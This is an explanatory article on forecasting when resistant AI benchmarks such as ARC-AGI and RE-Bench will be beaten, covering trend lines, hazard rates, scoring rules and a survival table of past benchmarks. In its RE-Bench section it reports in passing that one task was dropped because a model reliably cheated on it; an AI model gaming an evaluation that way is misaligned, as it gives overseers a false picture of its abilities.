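# Forecasting when a resistant AI benchmark will fall: trend lines, hazard rates, fat tails and past cases

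## What it means for a benchmark to fall, and how a forecast of it is scored

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of grid puzzles that are easy for people, published by the AI researcher François Chollet in 2019. Language models scored almost nothing on it for four years, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the test report from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark.

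A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and governments rely on benchmark scores when deciding what to deploy and what to regulate (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 2026), so it helps to know in advance when a hard benchmark is likely to fall. Forecasters can extend the trend line of past scores, compare the benchmark with earlier ones, estimate the rate at which unbeaten benchmarks fall each year, or give sudden jumps more probability than the trend suggests. Comparing these methods requires a precise event to forecast and a rule for scoring the forecasts.

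A *resistant benchmark* is a test on which the best AI score has stayed far below its ceiling despite serious attempts. Akhtar and colleagues use "stagnated" for benchmarks where the leading models bunch together short of the ceiling, and "saturated" for those where they bunch near it. The best score on a resistant benchmark need not be close to zero. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that programs built on brute-force search reached 20% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and that the record had risen to only 33% four years and two more public competitions later. A *fall* is the first time the best verified score, measured under a stated protocol, passes a threshold fixed in advance.

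### Fixing the event in advance

ARC-AGI-1 shows how much hangs on that definition. ARC Prize had offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85% on a private set of 100 tasks, with about $10 of computing per entry. It also ran a public leaderboard on a separate "semi-private" set, which commercial models could attempt over the internet with up to $10,000 of computing. OpenAI's preview model ran on the semi-private set at two levels of effort, the higher using roughly 172 times the computing of the lower. Whether the benchmark fell that December depends on the rule:

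| Rule | Best score under it | Fall? |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, private set, contest limits | 55.5% | No |
| 85%, semi-private set, at most $10,000 | 75.7% | No |
| 85%, semi-private set, no cost limit | 87.5% | Yes |
| 75%, semi-private set, at most $10,000 | 75.7% | Yes at $26 a task, no at $200 |

Anyone who waits to see the scores before choosing the rule for when a benchmark has fallen can make a forecast right or wrong. The cost limit matters as much as the threshold, because a method that searches through candidate answers scores higher the longer it runs. Chollet and colleagues estimated that an existing method could reach 85% by writing and testing about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of several million dollars. They concluded that a score describes a method run on a particular budget.

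Even a budget in dollars is ambiguous if the model has no set price. OpenAI had not yet put the preview model on sale, so its costs were estimates, which later changed. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* quotes $6,677 from ARC Prize's page for the lower-effort run on the 400 public tasks. That page now gives $66,772, although the run's 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900 at the $80 per million that the page cites. For the semi-private run, the page gives $2,680, well under the $10,000 limit. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the successor benchmark, puts the cost at about $200 per task, or $20,000 for the hundred tasks, which is twice the limit.

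A rule also has to say which systems count. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the version ARC Prize had tested, and it scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting, according to *ARC-AGI-2*.

The software around a model can change its score more than a new model does. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the series, consists of small interactive games. A *harness*, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back, decides what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with a plain harness that is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. With a threshold of 85%, the benchmark fell under only one of the two harnesses on the same day. Press coverage then compared the 99.9% with an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8%, which came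 from the plain harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had made this comparison itself.

An official leaderboard does not settle every dispute. ARC Prize's testing policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, yet the Astra runs it published cost between $17,332 and $49,791. The policy also calls for one run per model, with no averaging. If each of 100 tasks is an independent pass or fail, a system that solves 82% on average will score 85% or more in roughly one run out of four. Bad luck can also keep a system that averages 86% below the 85% threshold and delay the recorded fall. But when many entrants are close to the threshold, a single lucky run is enough to bring the fall forward.

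### Two forms of the question

Forecasters can express the same uncertainty by predicting the best score on a given date or the date when the best score will pass a given level. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a 2025 survey by the AI Digest that took the first approach. The survey asked 421 people to predict end-of-year scores on five benchmarks, including FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) and Cybench (cybersecurity contests).

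Answers to one form convert into answers to the other. Write $M(t)$ for the best verified score up to date $t$, and $T_c$ for the date on which that score first reaches level $c$. The best score so far can never go down, so it has reached $c$ by date $t$ exactly when the crossing date is $t$ or earlier:

$$P(T_c \le t) = P(M(t) \ge c).$$

Suppose a forecaster gives the best score at the end of 2027 a 50% chance of being at least 40 and a 20% chance of being at least 85. If the threshold for a fall is 85, this forecast implies a 20% chance that the benchmark falls by the end of 2027. The median date for passing 40 is the end of 2027. The median date for passing 85 is later, and finding it takes score forecasts for later years, because each dated forecast gives only one point on the curve for $T_{85}$. Converting score forecasts to dates this way fails if the question concerns the newest model's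 score, which can be lower than the record.

Forecasts can differ depending on whether a question fixes the year or the probability. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about when machines would reach various milestones. Half estimated the probability of reaching a milestone by fixed years, and half estimated the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. Both sets of answers describe the same cumulative curve, so they should agree on average. But for machines that outperform people at every task, the 50% point was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate and averaged the two. A recorded forecast is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of its question.

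### Survival, hazard and censoring

The date form has a ready-made mathematics, which statisticians developed for deaths and machine failures. Let $T$ be the time from a benchmark's release to its fall. The *survival function* $S(t) = P(T > t)$ is the probability that the benchmark is still standing at age $t$. The *hazard rate* $h(t)$ is the chance of a fall per unit of time at age $t$, given that none has happened yet:

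$$h(t) = \lim_{\Delta \to 0} \frac{P(t \le T < t + \Delta \mid T \ge t)}{\Delta}.$$

To reach age $t$ a benchmark has to get through every short interval before it, and it gets through an interval of length $\Delta$ at age $u$ with probability of about $1 - h(u)\Delta$. Multiplying all these together gives $S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$, and when the hazard is constant this shrinks to

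$$S(t) = e^{-ht}.$$

If the hazard rate $h$ is constant, a single probability determines the whole survival curve. A 20% chance of a fall within a year means $e^{-h} = 0.8$, so $h = 0.223$ per year. The chance of still standing is 64% after two years and 51% after three, and the median lifetime is $\ln 2 / h$, about 3.1 years. The one-year probability (0.20) is a little lower than the hazard rate (0.223) because the number of benchmarks still standing, and so able to fall, shrinks during the year. A constant hazard is also memoryless, meaning that a benchmark that has stood for five years has the same 20% chance of falling in the next year as one released yesterday. Whether real benchmarks behave this way has to be checked against data.

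Data on benchmark lifetimes are incomplete because some benchmarks are still standing. On 5 December 2024, ARC-AGI-1 was five years old and nobody had beaten it, so its lifetime was known only to be more than five years. Statisticians call such a case *censored*. Leaving out censored cases underestimates how long benchmarks last. Suppose one benchmark fell after one year, another fell after two, and a third is still standing after five. The two that fell lasted 1.5 years on average. Counting all three gives two falls in eight *benchmark-years* (a benchmark-year is one benchmark standing for one year), a hazard of 0.25 per year. If the hazard is constant, the expected lifetime is four years.

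The term "hazard rate" has another use in writing about AI. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies it to the chance that an AI agent fails in each further minute of a long task, with the minutes measured by how long a person would need. This rate applies within a single attempt and has no bearing on how many years a benchmark stands. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord no longer treats it as constant.

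### Fat tails

A distribution is *fat-tailed* when it gives extreme outcomes much more probability than a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same centre and spread. Suppose the best score on a benchmark has risen by an average of 3 points a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A rise of 28 points in one year is then five standard deviations above the average. The normal distribution gives a rise at least that large a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed curve, gives it about 1 in 620 when rescaled to the same standard deviation. The two curves make similar predictions for ordinary years, so a few years of scores provide little evidence about which is right.

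Lifetimes can have fat tails too, but these have the opposite effect, and some benchmarks stand far longer than a constant hazard would make likely. This happens when a collection mixes easy and hard benchmarks, each with its own constant hazard. The easy ones fall early, leaving mostly hard ones, so the group's hazard declines with age. Ord makes the same point about mixtures of easy and hard tasks.

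### Grading a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives a benchmark a 10% chance of falling within the year. Let $p$ be that probability, and let $y$ be 1 if the fall happens and 0 if it does not. The *Brier score* is

$$(p - y)^2,$$

and the *log score* is $-\ln p$ if the fall happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it does not. Lower is better on both. If the benchmark falls, the 10% forecast gets a Brier score of $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and a log score of 2.30. If it stands, the scores are 0.01 and 0.105. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 on the Brier score whatever happens, which *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasters, uses as the mark of an uninformed forecast. Conventions differ: Brier's original formula adds up the errors on both outcomes and runs from 0 to 2, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out, so a published figure needs its formula beside it.

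Both rules are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the general theory. For the Brier score, if the forecaster believes $q$ and states $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its slope in $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so it is lowest, and therefore best, at $p = q$.

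The Brier and log scores treat surprises very differently. If a benchmark falls after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the Brier score is 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 for a forecaster who said 10%. The log score doubles, from 2.30 to 4.61, and a forecast of exactly zero gets an infinite penalty. This difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose one fall occurs in twenty benchmark-years. A forecaster who says 1% every time narrowly beats one who says 10% every time on the average Brier score, 0.0491 to 0.0500, but clearly loses on the average log score, 0.240 to 0.215. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can disagree in this way about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data. Both rules are in use, the Brier score at the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and the log score at Metaculus. For rare and sudden falls, the log score distinguishes "unlikely" from "practically impossible"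 far better, but one bad miss can dominate the average.

An average Brier score near 0.05 looks excellent beside the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but it mostly reflects how rarely benchmarks fall. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns against comparing Brier scores between sets of questions with different base rates. A comparison of two methods for forecasting falls therefore has to use the same benchmarks over the same years.

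A forecast that gives a whole distribution over scores or dates is usually graded with the *continuous ranked probability score*. For each possible value, this score compares the forecast probability that the outcome would be at or below that value with what happened (1 if it was, 0 if not) and squares the difference. It then adds up the squares along the whole scale, which amounts to summing the Brier scores for every threshold. If the forecast is a single number given with complete certainty, the score equals the distance between that number and the outcome. If the benchmark has not yet fallen, the sum over dates can run only up to today.

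### What a median leaves out

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a probability near 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Calibration alone is a weak test. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every second day. One says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and the other says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

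Much of the published record on benchmarks cannot be put even to that test, because it consists of medians. The benchmark results of the 2025 survey are the median of the forecasters' own medians, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. An outcome is supposed to be equally likely to land above or below a median, so a single outcome can't show whether the median was a good forecast. With a long list of questions, one could check whether about half the outcomes landed above their medians. In the survey four of five did, but even perfect medians would put at least four of five independent outcomes on the same side 37.5% of the time.

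We can still score a median forecast by its distance from the outcome. The survey's median for Cybench was 62% and the outcome was 82%, a miss of 20 percentage points. The aggregate omits the spread around the forecasters' medians, so we can't tell from it whether the miss should have surprised them.

For a resistant benchmark, the forecast chance of a fall depends mostly on the spread of the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecast for the best 2026 score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, as 14%, and adds that recent results already suggested this was substantially too low. If the threshold for a fall is 85%, a median of 14% implies only that the forecast chance of a fall by then was below one half. An expert who thought a fall impossible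 and an expert who gave it a 40% chance could both have given a median score of 14%.

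## Extending the trend line

Trend extrapolation fits a smooth curve to a benchmark's past scores and extends it. The forecaster does not have to guess what researchers will invent, because the curve's slope already includes the average effect of the new training methods, better data and larger computers that arrived while the trend formed.

Similar forecasts have worked for other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, forecast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to solar modules, using only the data available at each past date. The trends were steady enough to support forecasts without other information about each technology. AI also has steady trends, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND that language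 models drafted and staff checked. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its training computing, have held over several orders of magnitude.

### From past scores to a date

The forecaster first takes the running best score, $M(t)$. A straight line through percentages would eventually pass 100%, so the next step is to convert each score $p$ (as a fraction) to its *log-odds*:

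$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2 and 90% has 2.2. A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped *logistic* curve in percentages, which is steepest at 50% and flattens near 0% and 100%. The forecaster fits the line and extends it until it reaches the threshold, which is 1.73 for a score of 85%.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 5%, then 10% a year later and 20% a year after that. The log-odds are −2.94, −2.20 and −1.39, a rise of about 0.78 a year, and the line reaches 1.73 four years after the last score. Other curves fit the same three scores to within two percentage points but give quite different dates:

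| Curve fitted to 5%, 10%, 20% | Years from the last score to 85% |
|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 4.0 |
| Logistic, ceiling 90% | 5.2 |
| Gompertz, ceiling 100% | 7.4 |
| Straight line in percentage points | 8.8 |

The Gompertz curve is also S-shaped, but it starts to slow down earlier, at 37% of its ceiling. The ceiling can be below 100% because some benchmarks contain faulty questions that no system can get right. If these questions put the ceiling below 85%, the benchmark will never fall at an 85% threshold.

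More data may not settle which curve to use. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the running best score on each of five well-known benchmarks. He compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. By this measure, the logistic curve fitted best on MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), with ceilings of 94% and 92%. The straight line fitted best on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The Gompertz curve fitted best on HumanEval (programming), but with an impossible ceiling of 104%, which Krakauer takes to mean that scores have not yet begun to level off.

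Most of these wins were narrow, even though models had already made most of the possible gains on these benchmarks. The logistic and Gompertz curves never differed by more than 1.3 AIC points on any benchmark, although they can predict dates years apart. Each fit used only seven to ten record scores, and each S-curve had four parameters.

A resistant benchmark gives the forecaster even less usable data. A score of 0% has no finite log-odds, so the forecaster must drop it or replace it with a small number, and the slope then depends on the number chosen. On a test of 100 tasks, going from one correct answer to two raises the log-odds by 0.70, about as much as going from 50% to 67%, so one lucky answer at such low scores can change the forecast date by years.

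### A forecast for RE-Bench, and its error bars

RE-Bench is a set of AI research and engineering tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, scored so that 1 matches an expert's result. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) extrapolated RE-Bench scores as part of AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI. It used five of the seven tasks, dropping one that models could pass by luck and another on which a model reliably cheated. It defined saturation as a score of 1.5, which is better than roughly 95% of human attempts. The best model at the time scored about 0.6.

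RE-Bench has no obvious maximum score, so Lifland and Jurkovic had to assume one. They fitted a logistic curve to the record scores, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25. The curve reached 1.5 "sometime in 2026". Changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by about half a year.

The 80% interval on Lifland and Jurkovic's graph reflects only uncertainty about the ceiling, and they warn that it does not represent what they believe. Lifland's own 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. They also expected the curve to be slightly too fast, since METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025.

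Another common way to draw error bars is to resample the past scores many times, refit the curve each time and see how much the date varies. This measures how precisely the data determine the chosen curve's parameters. It leaves out the chance that the curve has the wrong shape or that the pace will change. Resampling scores from a period of steady progress cannot produce a sudden jump. The method also treats the record scores as comparable, when each may come from different software and a different budget.

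### Forecasting ability instead of scores

When a benchmark's own scores say little, a forecaster can borrow a trend from other benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that each model has a single *latent ability*, an underlying skill level that determines its score on every test. Model $m$ has ability $C_m$. Benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$, the ability at which a model scores 50%, and a slope $\alpha_b$, which is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are closer together in difficulty. The expected score is

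$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test if a chain of shared tests connects them. The fit used no release dates, yet the ability of the best models rose almost in a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's gain is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates, uses the same method on a different scale.

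A forecaster can extend the ability line to estimate when it will be high enough for a given score. Ho and colleagues point out that ability is not really one number. Claude models score higher than the equation predicts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and lower on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. For a single benchmark, Ho and colleagues suggest that extending its own scores may sometimes work better.

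The other weakness affects resistant benchmarks most. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have scored well on those benchmarks yet and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. At 0.55 units a year, overestimating difficulty by half a unit makes the forecast date eleven months too late.

### Why steady ability can give a sudden fall

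The ability model also shows how a benchmark can fall suddenly while ability rises steadily. Write $a$ for ability, $b$ for difficulty and $s$ for $1/\alpha_b$, the spread of difficulty among the benchmark's tasks:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)/s}}.$$

One way to picture this is that a model solves every task whose difficulty is below its ability. If the tasks are all about equally hard, $s$ is small, and rising ability passes nearly all of them at about the same time. Solving the equation for ability gives

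$$a = b + s\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A score of 5% requires an ability of $b - 2.94s$ and a score of 75% requires $b + 1.10s$, so going from one to the other takes a rise of $4.04s$. If ability grows by one unit a year, that rise takes about five months when $s = 0.1$ and two years when $s = 0.5$. At Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.55 units a year, the same rises take about nine months and 3.7 years.

The climb from 0.1% to 5% takes a rise in ability of $3.96s$, almost the same as the climb from 5% to 75%. If $s = 0.1$ and ability rises by one unit a year, the score gains about five points in the first five months and seventy in the next five. On a test of 100 tasks, a model with an expected score of 0.1% will usually score zero. Observed scores therefore stay near zero and then rise quickly, even though the log-odds of success increase in a straight line throughout.

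A forecaster could predict the collapse if they knew $b$ and $s$, but a low score determines only the ratio $(a-b)/s$, which is $-3.89$ for a best score of 2%. If $s$ is 0.5, ability is 1.95 units below the benchmark's difficulty, and at 0.55 units a year the score reaches 50% in three and a half years. If $s$ is 0.125, the gap is 0.49 units and reaching 50% takes less than eleven months. A second, higher score would help distinguish these cases, but on 100 tasks the evidence might be only a rise from two correct answers to four.

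Steady growth in ability cannot explain every sudden fall. If $b$ and $s$ stay fixed, a benchmark that crosses the middle of its range quickly must also have risen quickly in log-odds through the lower part. On ARC-AGI-1, no single straight line fits both the slow climb from 20% to 33%, which was about 0.17 in log-odds a year, and the o3 preview's 75.7%, which was a further 1.84 within months. However, the preview was a different kind of system and was tested on a different task set.

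### Testing extrapolation on past data

The ability model would be a poor basis for forecasting if predicting ability first made forecasts worse. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of trend extrapolation on 38 language models and six benchmarks. Two versions fitted an S-curve directly to benchmark scores, using either the release date or the amount of computing used in training. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it to a benchmark score. The measure was either a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, or the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

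Pimpale and colleagues divided the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the earliest group and tested it on the next, then added that next group to the data and repeated the test. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for record-setting models:

| Intermediate step | Predicting from training computing | Predicting from release date |
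|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on the release date had smaller errors when they used a measure of ability as an intermediate step. The evidence is thin, because few models set records and some test periods lasted only two months. The six methods did not include a forecast of no change, so the results do not show how much better extrapolation does than that baseline.

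The first principal component did best, but many new models lacked the benchmark scores it needs. Pimpale and colleagues therefore used Elo ratings to forecast three benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps). They made one forecast for models in a simple software setup and another that included the best publicly reported setups:

| Benchmark | January 2026 forecast, simple / best setup | Target and median date | 95% interval |
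|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% / 87% | 90%, March 2026 (best) | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% / 66% | 90%, December 2026 (best) | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.73 / none | 1.0, December 2026 (simple) | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The software setup made a large difference to the forecast. With a simple setup, the predicted date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified moved from March 2026 to January 2028. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple setup and 62.2% in the best public one.

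Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low, since nearly all their data predated "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores on Cybench reached 82% by the end of 2025, 16 points above the forecast for the best setup, which supports the warning.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the top RE-Bench score would reach 1.0 around the end of 2026, while Lifland and Jurkovic's curve reached 1.5 during 2026. The forecasts came two months apart and used the same kind of S-curve. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 1.67 and used scores from METR runs that involved little effort to get the best performance from the models. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a higher ceiling, dropped two tasks and allowed a method that makes several attempts and keeps the best.

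### Error bars from past mistakes

Farmer and Lafond drew their error bars from how wrong past forecasts had been. They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount $\mu$ plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In an ordinary regression line, by contrast, a bad year has no effect on the next one. If a forecaster estimates the drift from $m$ yearly changes and looks $\tau$ years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is proportional to

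$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}.$$

The $\tau$ term comes from the accumulated shocks, and the $\tau^2/m$ term comes from error in the estimated drift. With five years of data, forecasting ten years ahead instead of one raises the sum from 1.2 to 30, so the typical error becomes five times as large. The size of the yearly shocks is also estimated, so the errors follow Student's t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom rather than a normal curve. The t distribution has much fatter tails when there are few data points.

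They then made every forecast their data allowed up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all, each from five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice what it would be if yearly shocks were independent. The formula matched once they let each year's shock carry over partly into the next. Beyond about 11 years, they found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast.

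The same calculation applies only roughly to a benchmark's log-odds, because a record score can't go down the way a random walk can. Take a benchmark at 20% whose log-odds have risen by an average of 0.78 a year over four yearly changes, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The centre of the forecast reaches 85% in four years. To reach 85% within one year, the score would have to land 5.2 scale units above the centre. The chance of that is about 1 in 12 million under a normal curve and about 0.7% under the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The t-distribution gives a higher chance mostly because it allows for the uncertainty in estimating the size of the shocks from only four data points.

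### Breaks in the trend

Sarma and colleagues object that trend extrapolation "assumes continuity" and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. A forecaster can accept this and still defend the method, because error bars can allow for breaks that the forecast cannot predict. Farmer and Lafond did not separately model the several clear changes of trend in their data, but they based their error bars on a record that included the resulting errors. They found little evidence that the errors had heavier tails than their model implied.

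AI has had at least one such change since, when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Ho and colleagues tested how well extrapolating ability from the start of September 2024 would have predicted the following year. They chose that date because it was about the worst possible for the method. The forecast was only slightly too low, although every model that then raised the record was a reasoning model. Whether ability grew faster that year is disputed.

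A small error in extrapolated ability can cause a large error in the forecast score, so an extrapolation that is nearly right about AI in general can still miss the fall of a particular benchmark. Suppose the extrapolation is 0.2 units too low, which is about four months of progress at the usual rate. On a benchmark with $s = 0.1$, that shifts the log-odds by 2, so a model forecast to score 20% would actually score 65%.

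Farmer and Lafond's result also applies to a narrower set of cases than the objection does. They began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, so their evidence supports extending a trend that already exists. A benchmark that has stayed near zero for years looks more like the technologies they dropped, because its own scores show no trend to extend.

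## Comparing a benchmark with past benchmarks

A forecaster with no trend to extend can still look at what happened to other benchmarks. In the *reference class* method, the forecaster first checks how long similar past benchmarks lasted, then adjusts for anything particular to the new one.

The best argument for working in this order is that the details of a hard test mostly explain why current methods fail on it, while such tests are often solved by methods that nobody has built yet. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, appeared in April 2018. According to *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), GLUE's creators considered solving it "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods". They were right about the methods of the time, but GLUE saturated within about a year. A forecaster who had checked how long earlier language tests lasted would have found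 that models matched the human score for exact answers on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, 19 months after its launch.

The lifetimes of past benchmarks, like the slope of a trend line, already include the effects of new inventions. They also include the effects of long plateaus and faulty questions. A forecast based on these lifetimes needs no scores from the new benchmark, so it can be made even if every model scores zero. But it assumes that the new benchmark resembles the old ones in whatever determines how long a benchmark lasts.

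### Fifteen lifetimes

No published study appears to have fitted a survival curve to how long benchmarks last before they fall. Akhtar and colleagues come closest, but they recorded only whether each of 60 benchmarks was saturated at one point in time (29 were), without the date it became saturated. The table below and the calculations from it are therefore new, and use dates from public announcements, papers and leaderboards.

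Every benchmark counts as fallen in the first month when a publicly reported AI score on its standard test set reaches 85%, regardless of budget or software. Lifetimes run from calendar month to calendar month, and a few dates could be off by a month or two.

| Benchmark | Launch | First score of 85% or more | Lifetime (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (harder successor to GLUE) | May 2019 | T5, October 2019 | 5 |
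| ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzle games) | March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 6 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | October 2021 | A DeepMind model, November 2022 | 13 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | November 2023 | o3 preview, December 2024 | 13 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid puzzles) | March 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 13 |
| GLUE (language understanding) | April 2018 | XLNet, June 2019 | 14 |
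| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | July 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 14 at most |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | January 2025 | Still standing: 65% in April 2026 | Over 15 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | August 2024 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 20 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | June 2016 | nlnet, September 2018 | 27 |
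| MMLU (general knowledge) | September 2020 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 30 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | March 2021 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, specialised version, May 2024 | 38 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | November 2019 | o3 preview, December 2024 | 61 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead a classifier) | June 2017 | Still standing: 75% in December 2024 | Over 90 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge (working out what a pronoun refers to) | March 2011 | RoBERTa, November 2019 | 104 |

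The calculation uses each benchmark only for the period when its status is known. For the two standing benchmarks, that period ends on the date of the score in the table, so a later fall would not affect the calculation.

Some entries depend heavily on the rule. ARC-AGI-3 fell under only one of the two harnesses that ARC Prize used. ARC-AGI-2 nearly fell two months earlier, when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. FrontierMath Tier 4 had fallen by the time OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on a revised version of the problems, but an earlier model may have passed 85% first. SQuAD has two official scores. The exact-match score reached 85% in September 2018, but the more lenient score, which gives credit for overlapping words, reached it in 2017.

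Using the same score threshold for every benchmark does not make them equally demanding. Random guessing gets 50% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which offers two answers per question, and close to 0% on FrontierMath.

### Estimating the survival curve

Two of the fifteen lifetimes are censored. Without them, the median of the other thirteen is only 14 months.

The *Kaplan-Meier* method keeps censored cases for as long as they were under observation. It moves through the ages at which benchmarks fell. At each such age $t_i$, it counts the benchmarks still standing and under observation just beforehand, $n_i$, and the number that fell, $d_i$. The share that got through that step is $1 - d_i/n_i$, and the estimated survival function is the product of these shares:

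$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

| Age (months) | Under observation | Falls | Share that got through | Survival estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 14/15 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 0.87 |
| 13 | 13 | 3 | 10/13 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.46 |
| 27 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.30 |
| 38 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.23 |
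| 61 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.15 |
| 104 | 1 | 1 | 0/1 | 0.00 |

Humanity's Last Exam leaves the count at 15 months without lowering the curve, so eight benchmarks remain after the falls at 14 months but only seven are under observation at 20 months. The median lifetime, the first age at which the estimate is one half or less, is 20 months. Counting ARC-AGI-3 as still standing at six months, rather than fallen, raises the estimate at 20 months to 0.49 and leaves the median unchanged.

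The curve also gives a forecast for a benchmark that has already survived for some time. Humanity's Last Exam had not fallen after 15 months, where the curve is at 0.53. A year later the curve is at 0.38, so the exam's chance of surviving that year is 0.38/0.53, or 71%, and its chance of falling by April 2027 is 29%. The estimate uses no information about the exam except its age, so it would stay the same even if a fifth of the answer key turned out to be wrong.

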